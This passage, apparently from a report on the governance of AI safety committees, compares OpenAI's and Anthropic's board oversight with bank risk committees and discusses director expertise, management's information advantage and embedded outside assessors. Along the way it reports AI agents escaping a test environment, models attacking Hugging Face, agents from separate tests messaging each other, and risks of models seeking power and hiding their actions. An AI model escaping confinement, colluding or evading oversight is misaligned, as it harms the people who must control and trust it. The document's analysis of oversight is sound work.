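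The overlap does the most harm when the shared directors want to launch and the committee does not, which is the situation the committee exists to handle. A Foundation board with a majority of separate directors could then act against the Group without having to remove most of its own members. A full-time head could also help the Foundation make its case, but according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), it was still looking for an executive director in mid-2026.

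### Companies that founders control

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of its shareholder votes. Meta's outside directors may have no job at the company and no business with it, but if they dismissed him, he could vote them out at the next annual meeting.

Alphabet's founders control the shareholder vote, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not one of them. Directors could overrule him on a launch and keep their seats if the founders agreed with them, but they could do little if the founders also wanted the launch.

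OpenAI's directors in 2023 had more formal power than directors at either founder-controlled company, yet most of those who removed Altman soon lost their seats. The board depended on employees and Microsoft, but no charter mentioned this, so nobody could be sure how much power the directors had until they tried to use it. Directors at a founder-controlled company at least know in advance that the founder would win a dispute.

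Founders who hold most of the votes can make cautious decisions, such as delaying a profitable model, without investors being able to dismiss them, while a hired chief executive might fear for the job. But safety then depends on the founder's view of the risk, and an independent committee can give advice but can't force the founder to follow it.

Anthropic's founders cannot by themselves remove the directors the trust appoints, so those directors have more legal protection from the chief executive than Meta's directors do. If they dismissed the chief executive, they would still have to persuade the staff to stay, as OpenAI's directors had to in 2023.

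## What directors need to know

Even directors independent enough to oppose a chief executive need expertise to recognise a weak safety report. Companies use "expertise" to mean several things. Technical knowledge covers how developers train and test AI models and how the models fail. Risk management knowledge covers how organisations in any industry identify, measure and limit dangers, and how those methods fail. General business or legal experience covers how companies reach decisions, what laws and contracts require, and how managers argue for something they want.

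### Questioning a safety case

Suppose a company wants to release a model with extensive knowledge of biology. According to its safety case, tests show that the model gives novices little help in making weapons. As a precaution, a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests, and a separate monitor catches 90% of those that get past the filter. The remaining 1% is within the company's limit.

A director who knows the technology would ask whether the testers gave the model the tools customers will have, and how hard they tried to bring out its full ability. The director would also ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to.

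Suppose a safety case relies on a filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor that catches 90% of the rest, so that 1% get through. A director who knows risk management would question the 1%, because it is right only if the filter and the monitor fail independently. If the same trick fools both, as many as 10% of dangerous requests could get through. The director would also want to know who will check in six months that the filter still blocks 90%.

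A lawyer might ask whether the company set its limit before or after it saw the results, which staff disagreed, and what the company has promised regulators.

All of these questions are useful, but most boards already have members who can ask the lawyer's questions. In 2026, 64% of new directors at S&P 500 companies had experience as a chief executive or in finance, up from 59% a year earlier, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2026). Directors who can ask the other questions are much harder to find.

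### The argument for experts

The usual argument for putting experts on a safety committee is short:

- Directors must judge the evidence about a model themselves, because a committee that accepts every conclusion from managers adds nothing.
- People without specialist knowledge cannot judge that evidence.
- The committee therefore needs specialists.

Non-specialists can judge some technical questions. Jurors, for example, decide cases that turn on DNA or accounting after hearing experts question each other. In Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012), Bert Otto, an official at the US regulator of national banks, argued that members of a bank's risk committee need not be risk experts. He said they do need to understand the basics of risk management and know their bank thoroughly, and should "keep asking 'Why?'"

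Questioning the safety team is useful only if a director can tell an answer from an evasion. Any director can ask why outside testers got around a filter in an afternoon. But if the team replies that the testers used an unrealistic method, a director without technical knowledge has to take its word or ask someone else.

The argument also assumes that directors who understand a risk will want less of it. Research on banks gives some reason to doubt this.

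### Banks with more financial experts

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it.

*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, an earlier draft by Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), covered financial institutions with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008, between 193 and 322 each year. About three quarters were commercial banks, and nearly all the rest were savings institutions. The draft counted independent directors as experts if they worked or had worked at a financial institution, in a finance job at another kind of company, as a professional investor, or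 as an academic in a field such as finance or economics. On average, 22% of independent directors qualified in 2003 and 27% in 2008. More than a fifth of the institutions had no expert.

The draft measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Before the crisis, share prices were more volatile at banks with more experts and less volatile at banks with more independent directors. In the larger half of the sample, banks with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses. They had not lent more against property, though, so the experts do not seem to have led their banks into the mortgage boom.

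Bank stocks in the sample fell by 40% on average over 2007 and 2008. A bank whose proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher lost about five percentage points more. After the researchers controlled for property lending and a few other balance sheet features, that link was no longer statistically significant for the whole sample, but it held for the larger half of the banks. For those banks, the estimates imply that one more expert among ten independent directors was associated with a return about four or five percentage points lower. These estimates use only 91 to 114 institutions.

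Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) reported in a later summary that shares in banks with more experts also did significantly worse over the whole period, so the gains before the crisis did not make up for the losses.

None of this proves that the experts caused the losses, because a bank that wants to take risks might prefer financiers as directors. The 2014 article rules out one version of this explanation, in which a powerful chief executive picks experts to rubber-stamp a risky strategy.

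### Why experts might favour risk

Minton and colleagues suggest that expert directors may understand better than other directors how shareholders profit from risk. Suppose a bank with $20 million of capital makes a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $100 million. The bet breaks even on average, but shareholders gain $100 million if it wins and lose only their $20 million if it fails, so they gain $40 million on average. If it fails, depositors or the government's deposit insurance pay the other $80 million. A director who owes a duty to shareholders and understands this has a reason to approve the bet.

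A director who fully understood a dangerous AI model but put shareholders first could reasonably vote to release it. OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions gives its committee some protection against such votes. Directors at Alphabet and Amazon have no such rule.

The other explanation is that directors who have handled complicated securities for years may be too comfortable with them. The same could easily happen with AI, and a rule about the mission would not prevent it. Researchers see people trick models into misbehaving so often that they may come to regard it as normal.

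Fernandes and Fich (2009) reached nearly the opposite result. Among 398 American banks, those whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns during the crisis, were less likely to fail and received less bailout money.

The two teams measured expertise differently. Fernandes and Fich used directors' average years of experience in banking, according to their 2010 draft. The Minton definition is much broader, and commercial bankers made up only 12% of its experts. Perhaps experience of the business makes directors better at overseeing it, while a general background in finance mostly makes them more willing to take risks. That would fit the finding by Stulz and colleagues that banks had fewer bad loans when their voluntary risk committees had more expert members, although that study's definition of expertise was also loose. The teams also used different banks and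 controls, so this is only a guess. If it is right, an AI company should prefer a director who has tested models to one who has run a software business.

### JPMorgan's loss in 2012

JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion in 2012 on a flawed trading strategy at its London-based chief investment office. The bank had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. The committee's three members were the president of the American Museum of Natural History, the chief executive of a manufacturing and technology company, and the head of a family investment company who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. The magazine Bank Director called it a little unrealistic to expect them to oversee such a complex bank, even in the best circumstances.

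Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, defended the committee. He told senators that the London office had misinformed senior managers, and that "to the extent that we were misinformed, we were misinforming" the committee. If that is true, even a committee of former traders would have started with the wrong figures, but it would have been more likely to ask how the London office arrived at them.

JPMorgan responded by adding Timothy Flynn, the recently retired chairman of the accounting firm KPMG International, to the committee. Its board had been short of specialists for years. When the crisis began, only two of its 12 independent directors were financial experts by the broad Minton definition.

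The case is consistent with the Minton study. Directors who know a subject are better at spotting what managers have missed or hidden, but once they have the facts, they may still approve more risk than other people would. A safety committee needs members who can find problems and have a reason to care about people outside the company.

### OpenAI's committee, member by member

The five directors last known to sit on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have more varied backgrounds than JPMorgan's committee had.

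Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He can judge whether a test measures what the safety team thinks it does. For two years he was the only machine-learning researcher on the committee, so it had no one else with the same training to check his reading of a report.

**Paul Nakasone**, a retired general, commanded U.S. Cyber Command (Fortune, 2025). He is the obvious person to ask about the theft of model weights, or about a model like Astra that can break into well-protected systems. His experience is also relevant to models that misbehave. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, the company had to track them much as it would track human intruders.

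**Nicole Seligman** was Sony's general counsel, or chief lawyer. The committee's power comes from legal documents, including a contract that gives it "an effective approval right". If managers interpreted that phrase narrowly, Seligman would probably notice before the scientists did.

**Adam D'Angelo** co-founded and runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and was once Facebook's chief technology officer. He knows how companies make launch decisions when a deadline is close. He was also on the board that removed Sam Altman in 2023, so he has seen directors lose confidence in what a chief executive told them.

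Paul Christiano has the most direct experience with the committee's subject. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. At the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, he evaluated frontier models, including abilities relevant to national security.

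OpenAI's safety committee seems to lack a biologist, although the company's framework covers the danger of biological weapons. Nakasone knows cybersecurity, and Kolter and Christiano know AI research, but none of the five members has made a career in the life sciences. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who worked on using data to improve public health, is on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the committee.

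The committee is also short of people who have managed risk in an industry with a long record of accidents or losses. Nakasone comes closest. Robin Vince, another Foundation director, runs a bank that must have a risk committee by law. Adding either Vince or Desmond-Hellmann to the SSC would fill a gap without a search, but both also sit on the Group's board, so either appointment would increase the overlap between that board and the committee.

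### Why Christiano joined

Christiano explained why he joined the committee in the same statement where he estimated the risk of losing control of AI. He believes OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it "rises to the occasion", and he hopes to give the committee expertise at a critical moment. He was also encouraged that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders take the problem seriously.

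Christiano's worry begins with AI systems that can do AI research without people. He thinks fully automating this research could take from several months to several years. Better AI would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve AI further. He thinks this loop could produce more algorithmic progress within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade, and that the result would be superintelligent systems.

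Christiano also worries that rewarding AI agents for good results during training could teach them to get the reward by seeking power, evading human control and hiding what they have done. He wrote that recent incidents suggest the danger is not just theoretical. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die.

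Christiano knows these systems as well as almost anyone and is more worried than most directors, so familiarity doesn't always make experts complacent. But he is only one person, and the board chose him knowing his views. A board could as easily find a distinguished researcher who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, and a skills table in a company's annual report would list both as the same kind of expert.

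The committee's powers do not match Christiano's concerns very well. Automated research would happen inside OpenAI, where the committee's authority is least clear. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* made a similar point. But Christiano wrote that developers should slow down "as necessary", so he may press for a say over training as well.

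### How many boards have someone who knows AI

Most boards of companies that don't develop AI have far less AI expertise than OpenAI's committee. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Disclosed cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%, and technology expertise from 20% to 51%. From 2023 to 2025, the share of companies that listed AI as a risk rose from 12% to 83%.

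"Technology" is a loose label for a director's expertise. Business Chief (2026) points out that it would cover both a retired telecoms executive and a hands-on specialist in AI governance. American regulators dropped a plan to make companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, and no such rule exists for AI, so companies largely decide for themselves whom to call an expert.

The share of companies with an AI expert on the board is higher than the share of directors who are AI experts. According to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026), about one in eight companies in the S&P 500 (13%) has a director who knows AI. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* covered large and medium-sized companies in developed markets and found that the share with at least one AI expert on the board rose from 15% in December 2021 to 25% in June 2025.

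MSCI judged that only 14% of boards had effectively integrated AI expertise by mid-2025. Many had recruited an expert without making much use of them. For example, an AI researcher who sits on the pay committee adds little to the oversight of AI.

*Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) summarises an ISS finding that companies disclosing directors with AI expertise are concentrated in a few industries.

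In an MIT study, companies with AI-literate directors had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their peers'. Axios described this as evidence that an AI-savvy board is a major competitive advantage. But profitable technology companies are more likely to have such directors in the first place, so the directors may not explain the difference. Return on equity is also a poor guide to safety. It divides profit by shareholders' capital, so in good years a company can raise it by holding less capital, as the larger banks with more financial experts on their boards did before the 2008 crisis.

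Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* predicts that boards will train their existing directors as well as recruit new ones. Few seem to have started in an organised way. Axios reported a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 66% of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. It also cited a report from the National Association of Corporate Directors that only 17% of boards had a plan to educate directors about AI. Training could teach a director to ask whether a filter and a monitor fail independently, but it could hardly prepare one to argue with a safety team about test design.

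### A small pool with close ties

Banks have found it hard to recruit specialist directors, even though banking is an old and very large industry. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) covers 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. In the median case, one outside director in seven had ever held a managerial job at a bank. In 2020 the share was 17% at American banks and 24% elsewhere. In 2007, the year before it collapsed, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had only one director with banking experience. Its other directors included people from theatre, broadcasting and acting.

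Ferreira and colleagues attribute the low numbers at least partly to scarcity, because directors with banking experience hold more board seats than others. Regulation may also play a part. Differences between countries explain most of the variation in how independent bank boards are, but little of the variation in their experience. Countries set firm rules on independence and much weaker ones on knowledge, and boards seem to have responded to those rules.

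The pool of AI safety experts is small, and a handful of companies employ much of it. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 are an example. According to the letter from Korbak and colleagues, Tomek Korbak came to OpenAI from Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had interned at OpenAI, then led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI's models from outside. A committee that ruled out anyone with ties to a developer, a government tester or an outside assessor would have few candidates left.

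Christiano's own ties show how hard this is to avoid. He left OpenAI about five years before he joined the board, so he would pass the stock exchange's three-year test. He wrote on LessWrong that he owns no OpenAI equity. He also confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement and had not discussed this publicly before. Commenters described the agreement as barring former employees from disparaging the company, and one worried that his silence made him less likely to blow the whistle as a director. Christiano replied at length, and that commenter found his explanation reasonable. Another called the appointment disappointing and argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity.

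Financial News (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies recruit from government and academia to influence regulation. Christiano had designed and run government tests of leading companies' models. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it said he would be recused from that work and from OpenAI matters, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the recusal also means that the government lost some of the expertise in evaluating models that OpenAI's committee gained.

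Academics like Kolter and retired officials like Nakasone may be easier to keep independent, but their knowledge can go out of date, and faster in AI than in banking. The JPMorgan director who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985 was 27 years behind, but an AI researcher could fall badly behind in two or three years.

### Hiring the knowledge instead

A committee could instead hire advisers, as Alphabet's risk committee has the right to do. Advisers can spend weeks on one model, and the committee can choose a different specialist for each danger. Hiring advisers also lets a company appoint directors for their judgement and independence without requiring them to be scientists.

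Advisers depend on whoever hires them, and managers who choose an adviser also influence what the adviser is asked. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include cooling-off periods, which should help with conflicts of interest in a small pool of experts. But the assessors work within a scope agreed with the company, so the committee would be wise to select and instruct at least one adviser itself. Its right to resources from the Group should allow this.

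Advisers cannot vote, so directors still have to decide what to do with their advice. If a consultant tells the SSC that a filter is weak and the safety team insists that it is adequate, someone on the committee has to be able to follow the disagreement. Kolter and Christiano could do that for most questions about models. For biology, the committee could ask a virologist to review the test results before each major launch, while Kolter and Christiano check how the testers questioned the model.

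## What management knows and the committee does not

Directors on a safety committee and their advisers, such as virologists, can only review the test results that the company gives them. Employees choose the tests, run them and write up the results, and executives decide which write-ups reach the board and when. This creates an information asymmetry, in which executives know more about a risk than directors do. A manager can widen the gap without lying by running fewer tests, describing a bad result in general terms or sending it the night before the meeting.

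### Why managers may tell a strict board less

Directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. Adams and Ferreira (2005; final version 2007) modelled how this dual role affects what a board hears. In their model, a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but is also monitored more closely. Independent directors monitor hardest, so he has more reason to withhold information from them. Under some conditions, shareholders therefore do better with a friendlier board, because the chief executive tells it more.

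If this is right, a safety committee is in an awkward position, because it may be able to stop a chief executive's launch but offers him little advice he wants. Expert members could help a little. A safety team stuck on a monitoring problem might want Paul Christiano's opinion, and would have to describe the problem to get it.

A strict committee needs ways to get the facts without depending on the chief executive's goodwill. Making the committee friendlier would be a poor solution, because hearing about a danger doesn't help if directors never act on it.

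### How much a biased report can tell the board

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an interested party can credibly tell a decision-maker when lying carries no penalty and the listener cannot check what is said. Suppose the true risk of a model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only management knows it. The board chooses a level of caution on the same scale and wants it to equal the risk. Management always wants caution to be 0.1 below the risk, perhaps because it cares more than the board does about the cost of a delay.

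Precise risk reports do not work when management wants less caution than the board does. If the risk is 0.5 and management wants the board to act as if it were 0.4, management would report 0.4 to a board that believed its reports. The board would learn to add 0.1, management would then report 0.3, and soon the number would be meaningless.

A vague report can still be useful. Suppose management can only report "lower" or "higher", and the board sets its level of caution to the average risk in that group. If the dividing line were 0.5, the board would choose caution of 0.25 or 0.75. But if the risk were 0.55, management would want caution of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. It would therefore report "lower" even though the risk was above the line, so the board could not rely on reports divided at 0.5.

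The line between "lower" and "higher" is stable only at the risk level where management is indifferent between the board's two responses, which is 0.7. The board then responds to "lower" (a risk from 0 to 0.7) with caution of 0.35 and to "higher" (0.7 to 1) with caution of 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, management wants caution of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both responses.

A third message is not possible. Management will report honestly only if each group is narrower than the one below it by 0.4, which is four times the disagreement, and three such groups do not fit between 0 and 1.

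The board's mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between the caution it chooses and the right amount, is about 0.031. It would be 0.083 with no message at all and 0 with full knowledge. The results for other levels of disagreement, assuming the most informative report possible, are:

| How much less caution management wants | Credible messages | Board's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
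| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.083 |

Management's reports are vaguest where the board most needs detail. A board told that a risk is "lower" cannot tell whether it is 0.05 or 0.65, and treats both as 0.35.

Management's average loss is also higher, at 0.041 by the same measure, compared with 0.01 if the board always knew the truth. Managers therefore have a reason to agree in advance to outside checks that make their reports believable, even though they would rather avoid a check when the news is bad.

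The model also explains why boards leave so much to managers. If the board let management choose the level of caution, the error would be 0.01, a third of the error when the board decides for itself from a vague report. But the model treats too little caution as no worse than too much. That assumption is reasonable for many business decisions, but not for decisions about an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic.

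Independence can make the problem worse. When deciding safety matters, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, while many of its employees own shares. The rule is good, but it probably widens the disagreement between directors and employees, so the directors can rely less on what managers tell them.

The model also assumes that managers know the risk, but OpenAI's managers had underestimated the AI model that escaped in July 2026. It assumes that the board cannot check what managers tell it, whereas a safety report contains test results that someone else could rerun. In the model, the board knows exactly how far management's wishes differ from its own, and the two sides meet only once. Real managers deal with the same directors for years and lose their trust if caught misleading them, and many would not lie anyway. This makes real reports more informative than the model predicts.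 However, directors come to trust managers whose reports later prove right, and a warning about a rare disaster may never be tested that way.

### What OpenAI's earlier directors say they never heard

Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, said on the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the company's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about its few formal safety processes. She thought this made it practically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

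Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to WilmerHale's finding that concern about product safety had not led to Altman's removal. His reply addressed why the directors acted, so it did not contradict Toner's account of what they had heard. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events. OpenAI had earlier described his ownership of the fund as temporary and said he had no financial interest in it.

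The ChatGPT complaint is the best known but not the strongest. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", using a refined version of a kind of model that customers could already use, and few people expected it to matter much. Managers may have thought in good faith that it was not worth the board's time. A charter that requires them to report "major" launches would still depend on their judgment of which launches were major.

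The complaints about safety approvals are more serious. According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Hagey also describes a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India without the joint board's approval. Nobody told OpenAI's outside directors about it during a six-hour meeting, and one of them then found out by chance from an employee in the hallway. Toner caught the other problem by asking for a document. Both cases are worse than the ChatGPT launch because the directors were relying on the approvals as a safeguard.

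Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a long memo about Altman, the chief executive, at the outside directors' request. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the concerns disappear. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The directors, who had relied on Altman for the facts about safety, therefore needed other insiders to make the case against him.

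Toner and Tasha McCauley made similar complaints under oath at the Musk trial, where Altman denied trying to deceive the board. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, makes broader accusations in *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), including that Altman "repeatedly lied" to board members. Fortune (2025) reports that the group produced the report with another watchdog and drew on a range of sources. The report is a useful collection of accusations but weaker evidence than the testimony.

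### What the committee's chair has a right to see

The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI is meant to keep directors from being left out again. Under clause 10, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), may attend meetings of the OpenAI Group board and its committees. He receives everything that managers regularly share with that board, along with anything else they share with it about AI safety and security.

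Kolter's right under clause 10 would have helped with the six-hour meeting only if someone had mentioned the Indian test there. A result that managers do not share with the Group's board will not reach him this way. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Clause 10 does not let Kolter attend the advisory group's meetings or read its papers.

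As last known, the SSC's other members also sit on the Group's board or observe its meetings. This overlap between the two boards makes the committee less independent but better informed.

Clause 13 may be more useful because it does not depend on the Group's board. The Foundation's right to the Group's staff and resources includes reasonable access to the Group's advanced research and AI models. The committee could use this right to have an adviser test an unreleased model, or to question the engineer who ran a test. But directors can only ask for things they know exist. They would not have learned from the clause that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages, which OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026.

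A rule that managers must quickly tell the committee chair about every crossed threshold could also cover AI systems breaking out of test environments and dissent within the advisory group. Failing to report any of these would then clearly break the rule.

Directors of most American companies have a strong right to information. Delaware law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Anthropic's directors can use this right to look at a safety test, but the trustees who appoint most of them are not directors and would need a separate right.

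### Who the committee would call about safety

Chairs of bank risk committees told researchers that they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, who could phone them early with bad news. It is not clear who would do this for the SSC. One candidate is the head of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. The head of preparedness was on the committee when it started in 2024.

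In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock-market listing, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

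OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle separate risks, and they mainly dispute whether those leaders still amount to a team. Constantin wrote that no single team holds the whole picture any more, but that was before OpenAI named Jain as the person to whom those leaders all report. Having one executive responsible for all the risks could make things simpler for the committee.

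It would also make Jain the committee's main source of information. Jain manages the staff who run the tests and speaks for the company when it withholds a model, so the committee would be wise to also hear from the three research leaders separately. Risks that fall between their areas need particular attention. For example, the Hugging Face attack began as a cybersecurity test, but the danger came from the models' own misbehaviour.

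OpenAI has not said publicly whether its Safety and Security Committee knew about the reorganisation beforehand. A bank could not leave its risk committee out of such a change, because the law requires the chief risk officer to report to the committee. Even if the change was harmless, the company should have to tell the committee before the Financial Times reports it.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own rules. Companies usually have them report to a board committee to keep them independent of the managers they check.

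An internal auditor at an AI company could check whether staff ran every test the safety framework requires, or whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results. These checks would not require judging how dangerous a model is, and could be more valuable than such a judgment. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked in June 2026 whether the tools for monitoring models' written reasoning were switched on for the cybersecurity tests. They were off, and the company learned this only after the attack.

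The memorandum requires an audit and risk committee at the Group, not the Foundation. Internal auditors would normally report to that committee. Kolter can attend its meetings under clause 10, and the SSC could itself request audits through the Foundation's right of access to the Group's staff.

### Employees with bad news

The employee who spoke to a director in the hallway took a personal risk. A good reporting system would make such conversations safer and less dependent on luck.

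In April 2024 OpenAI introduced a 24-hour hotline that lets employees raise concerns anonymously. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and the company may share "certain issues" with the board's audit committee. Employees may also go to government agencies, including the California attorney general, but OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. That distinction can be hard for a safety researcher to apply, because the evidence for a concern may describe how the company trains its models.

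One version of the policy lists examples of misconduct, including breaking AI safety laws and "intentional violations" of OpenAI's own safety policies. Many serious safety problems are honest mistakes, such as a badly designed test, rather than intentional violations. The policy partly addresses this by inviting employees to report concerns that are not on the list or that they are unsure about.

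AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, welcomed OpenAI's separate category for AI safety concerns, which includes examples such as gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These reports go to subject experts and senior leaders, and may also go to the SSC. AIWI could not tell whether the experts work for OpenAI.

The word "potentially" lets the company decide whether the committee sees a report. If a report accuses senior leaders of hiding a test result, those leaders should not make that decision. The committee could fix this by running its own inbox or by requiring the hotline's operator to copy it on every safety report.

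California's SB 53 partly addresses this gap by requiring large frontier developers to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger. The company must update the employee every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. At OpenAI, reports that reach the Group's directors this way should also reach Kolter under clause 10.

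Three months can still be too long to wait, because a company can train and release a model in less time. The law also cannot do much about employees' fear of speaking up. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 wrote that colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns, and frightened employees may not trust an anonymous form either.

### METR's researchers inside Anthropic

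Outside assessors do not depend on the company for their careers, and they can check test results that directors cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself, a gap that directors also face.

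Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, including details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

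The terms of an earlier review were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not ask for any redactions.

The new access soon led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Directors who read only management's report could have missed this possibility.

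METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. On December 4, Anthropic refused to give it the missing information or the unredacted report. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

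Anthropic's directors should be able to see what the members of parliament could not, because they owe duties to the company and most of the redacted material comes from its own files. But it is not publicly clear whether METR's full findings routinely go to the board's safety and risk committee or to the trustees. Earlier in 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of several developers in a joint exercise, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the public version. A board committee should ask for this kind of private report.

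Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place at large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but METR has none of the formal powers that examiners have over a bank. Still, there is no obvious reason Anthropic could not ask METR to send the board a letter.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. The table shows what each assessor examines and who is known to receive its full findings.

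| Assessor | What it examines | Who gets the full findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Not publicly clear |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems | Not publicly clear |
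| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | The SSC |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the most promising terms for the committee. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff were to start six weeks of work at OpenAI in early December. OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the SSC will receive the complete findings. Directors could learn about unreleased models from someone other than management, which matters because the committee's powers over internal use are unclear.

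Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions directly to the committee if its contacts at OpenAI and the company's executives do not resolve them. The committee would then learn that a manager had refused to hand something over, which can be as revealing as a test result. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI except to cover costs such as computing.

Management still controls much of what Transluce sees. OpenAI chose a handful of models and some internal tests, approves the staff whom Transluce sends, and decides on requests for more. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined, and does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. This reporting helps only with documents that Transluce knows to ask for, and the chair's rights under clause 13 have the same weakness.

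Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement at length. Under these terms, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

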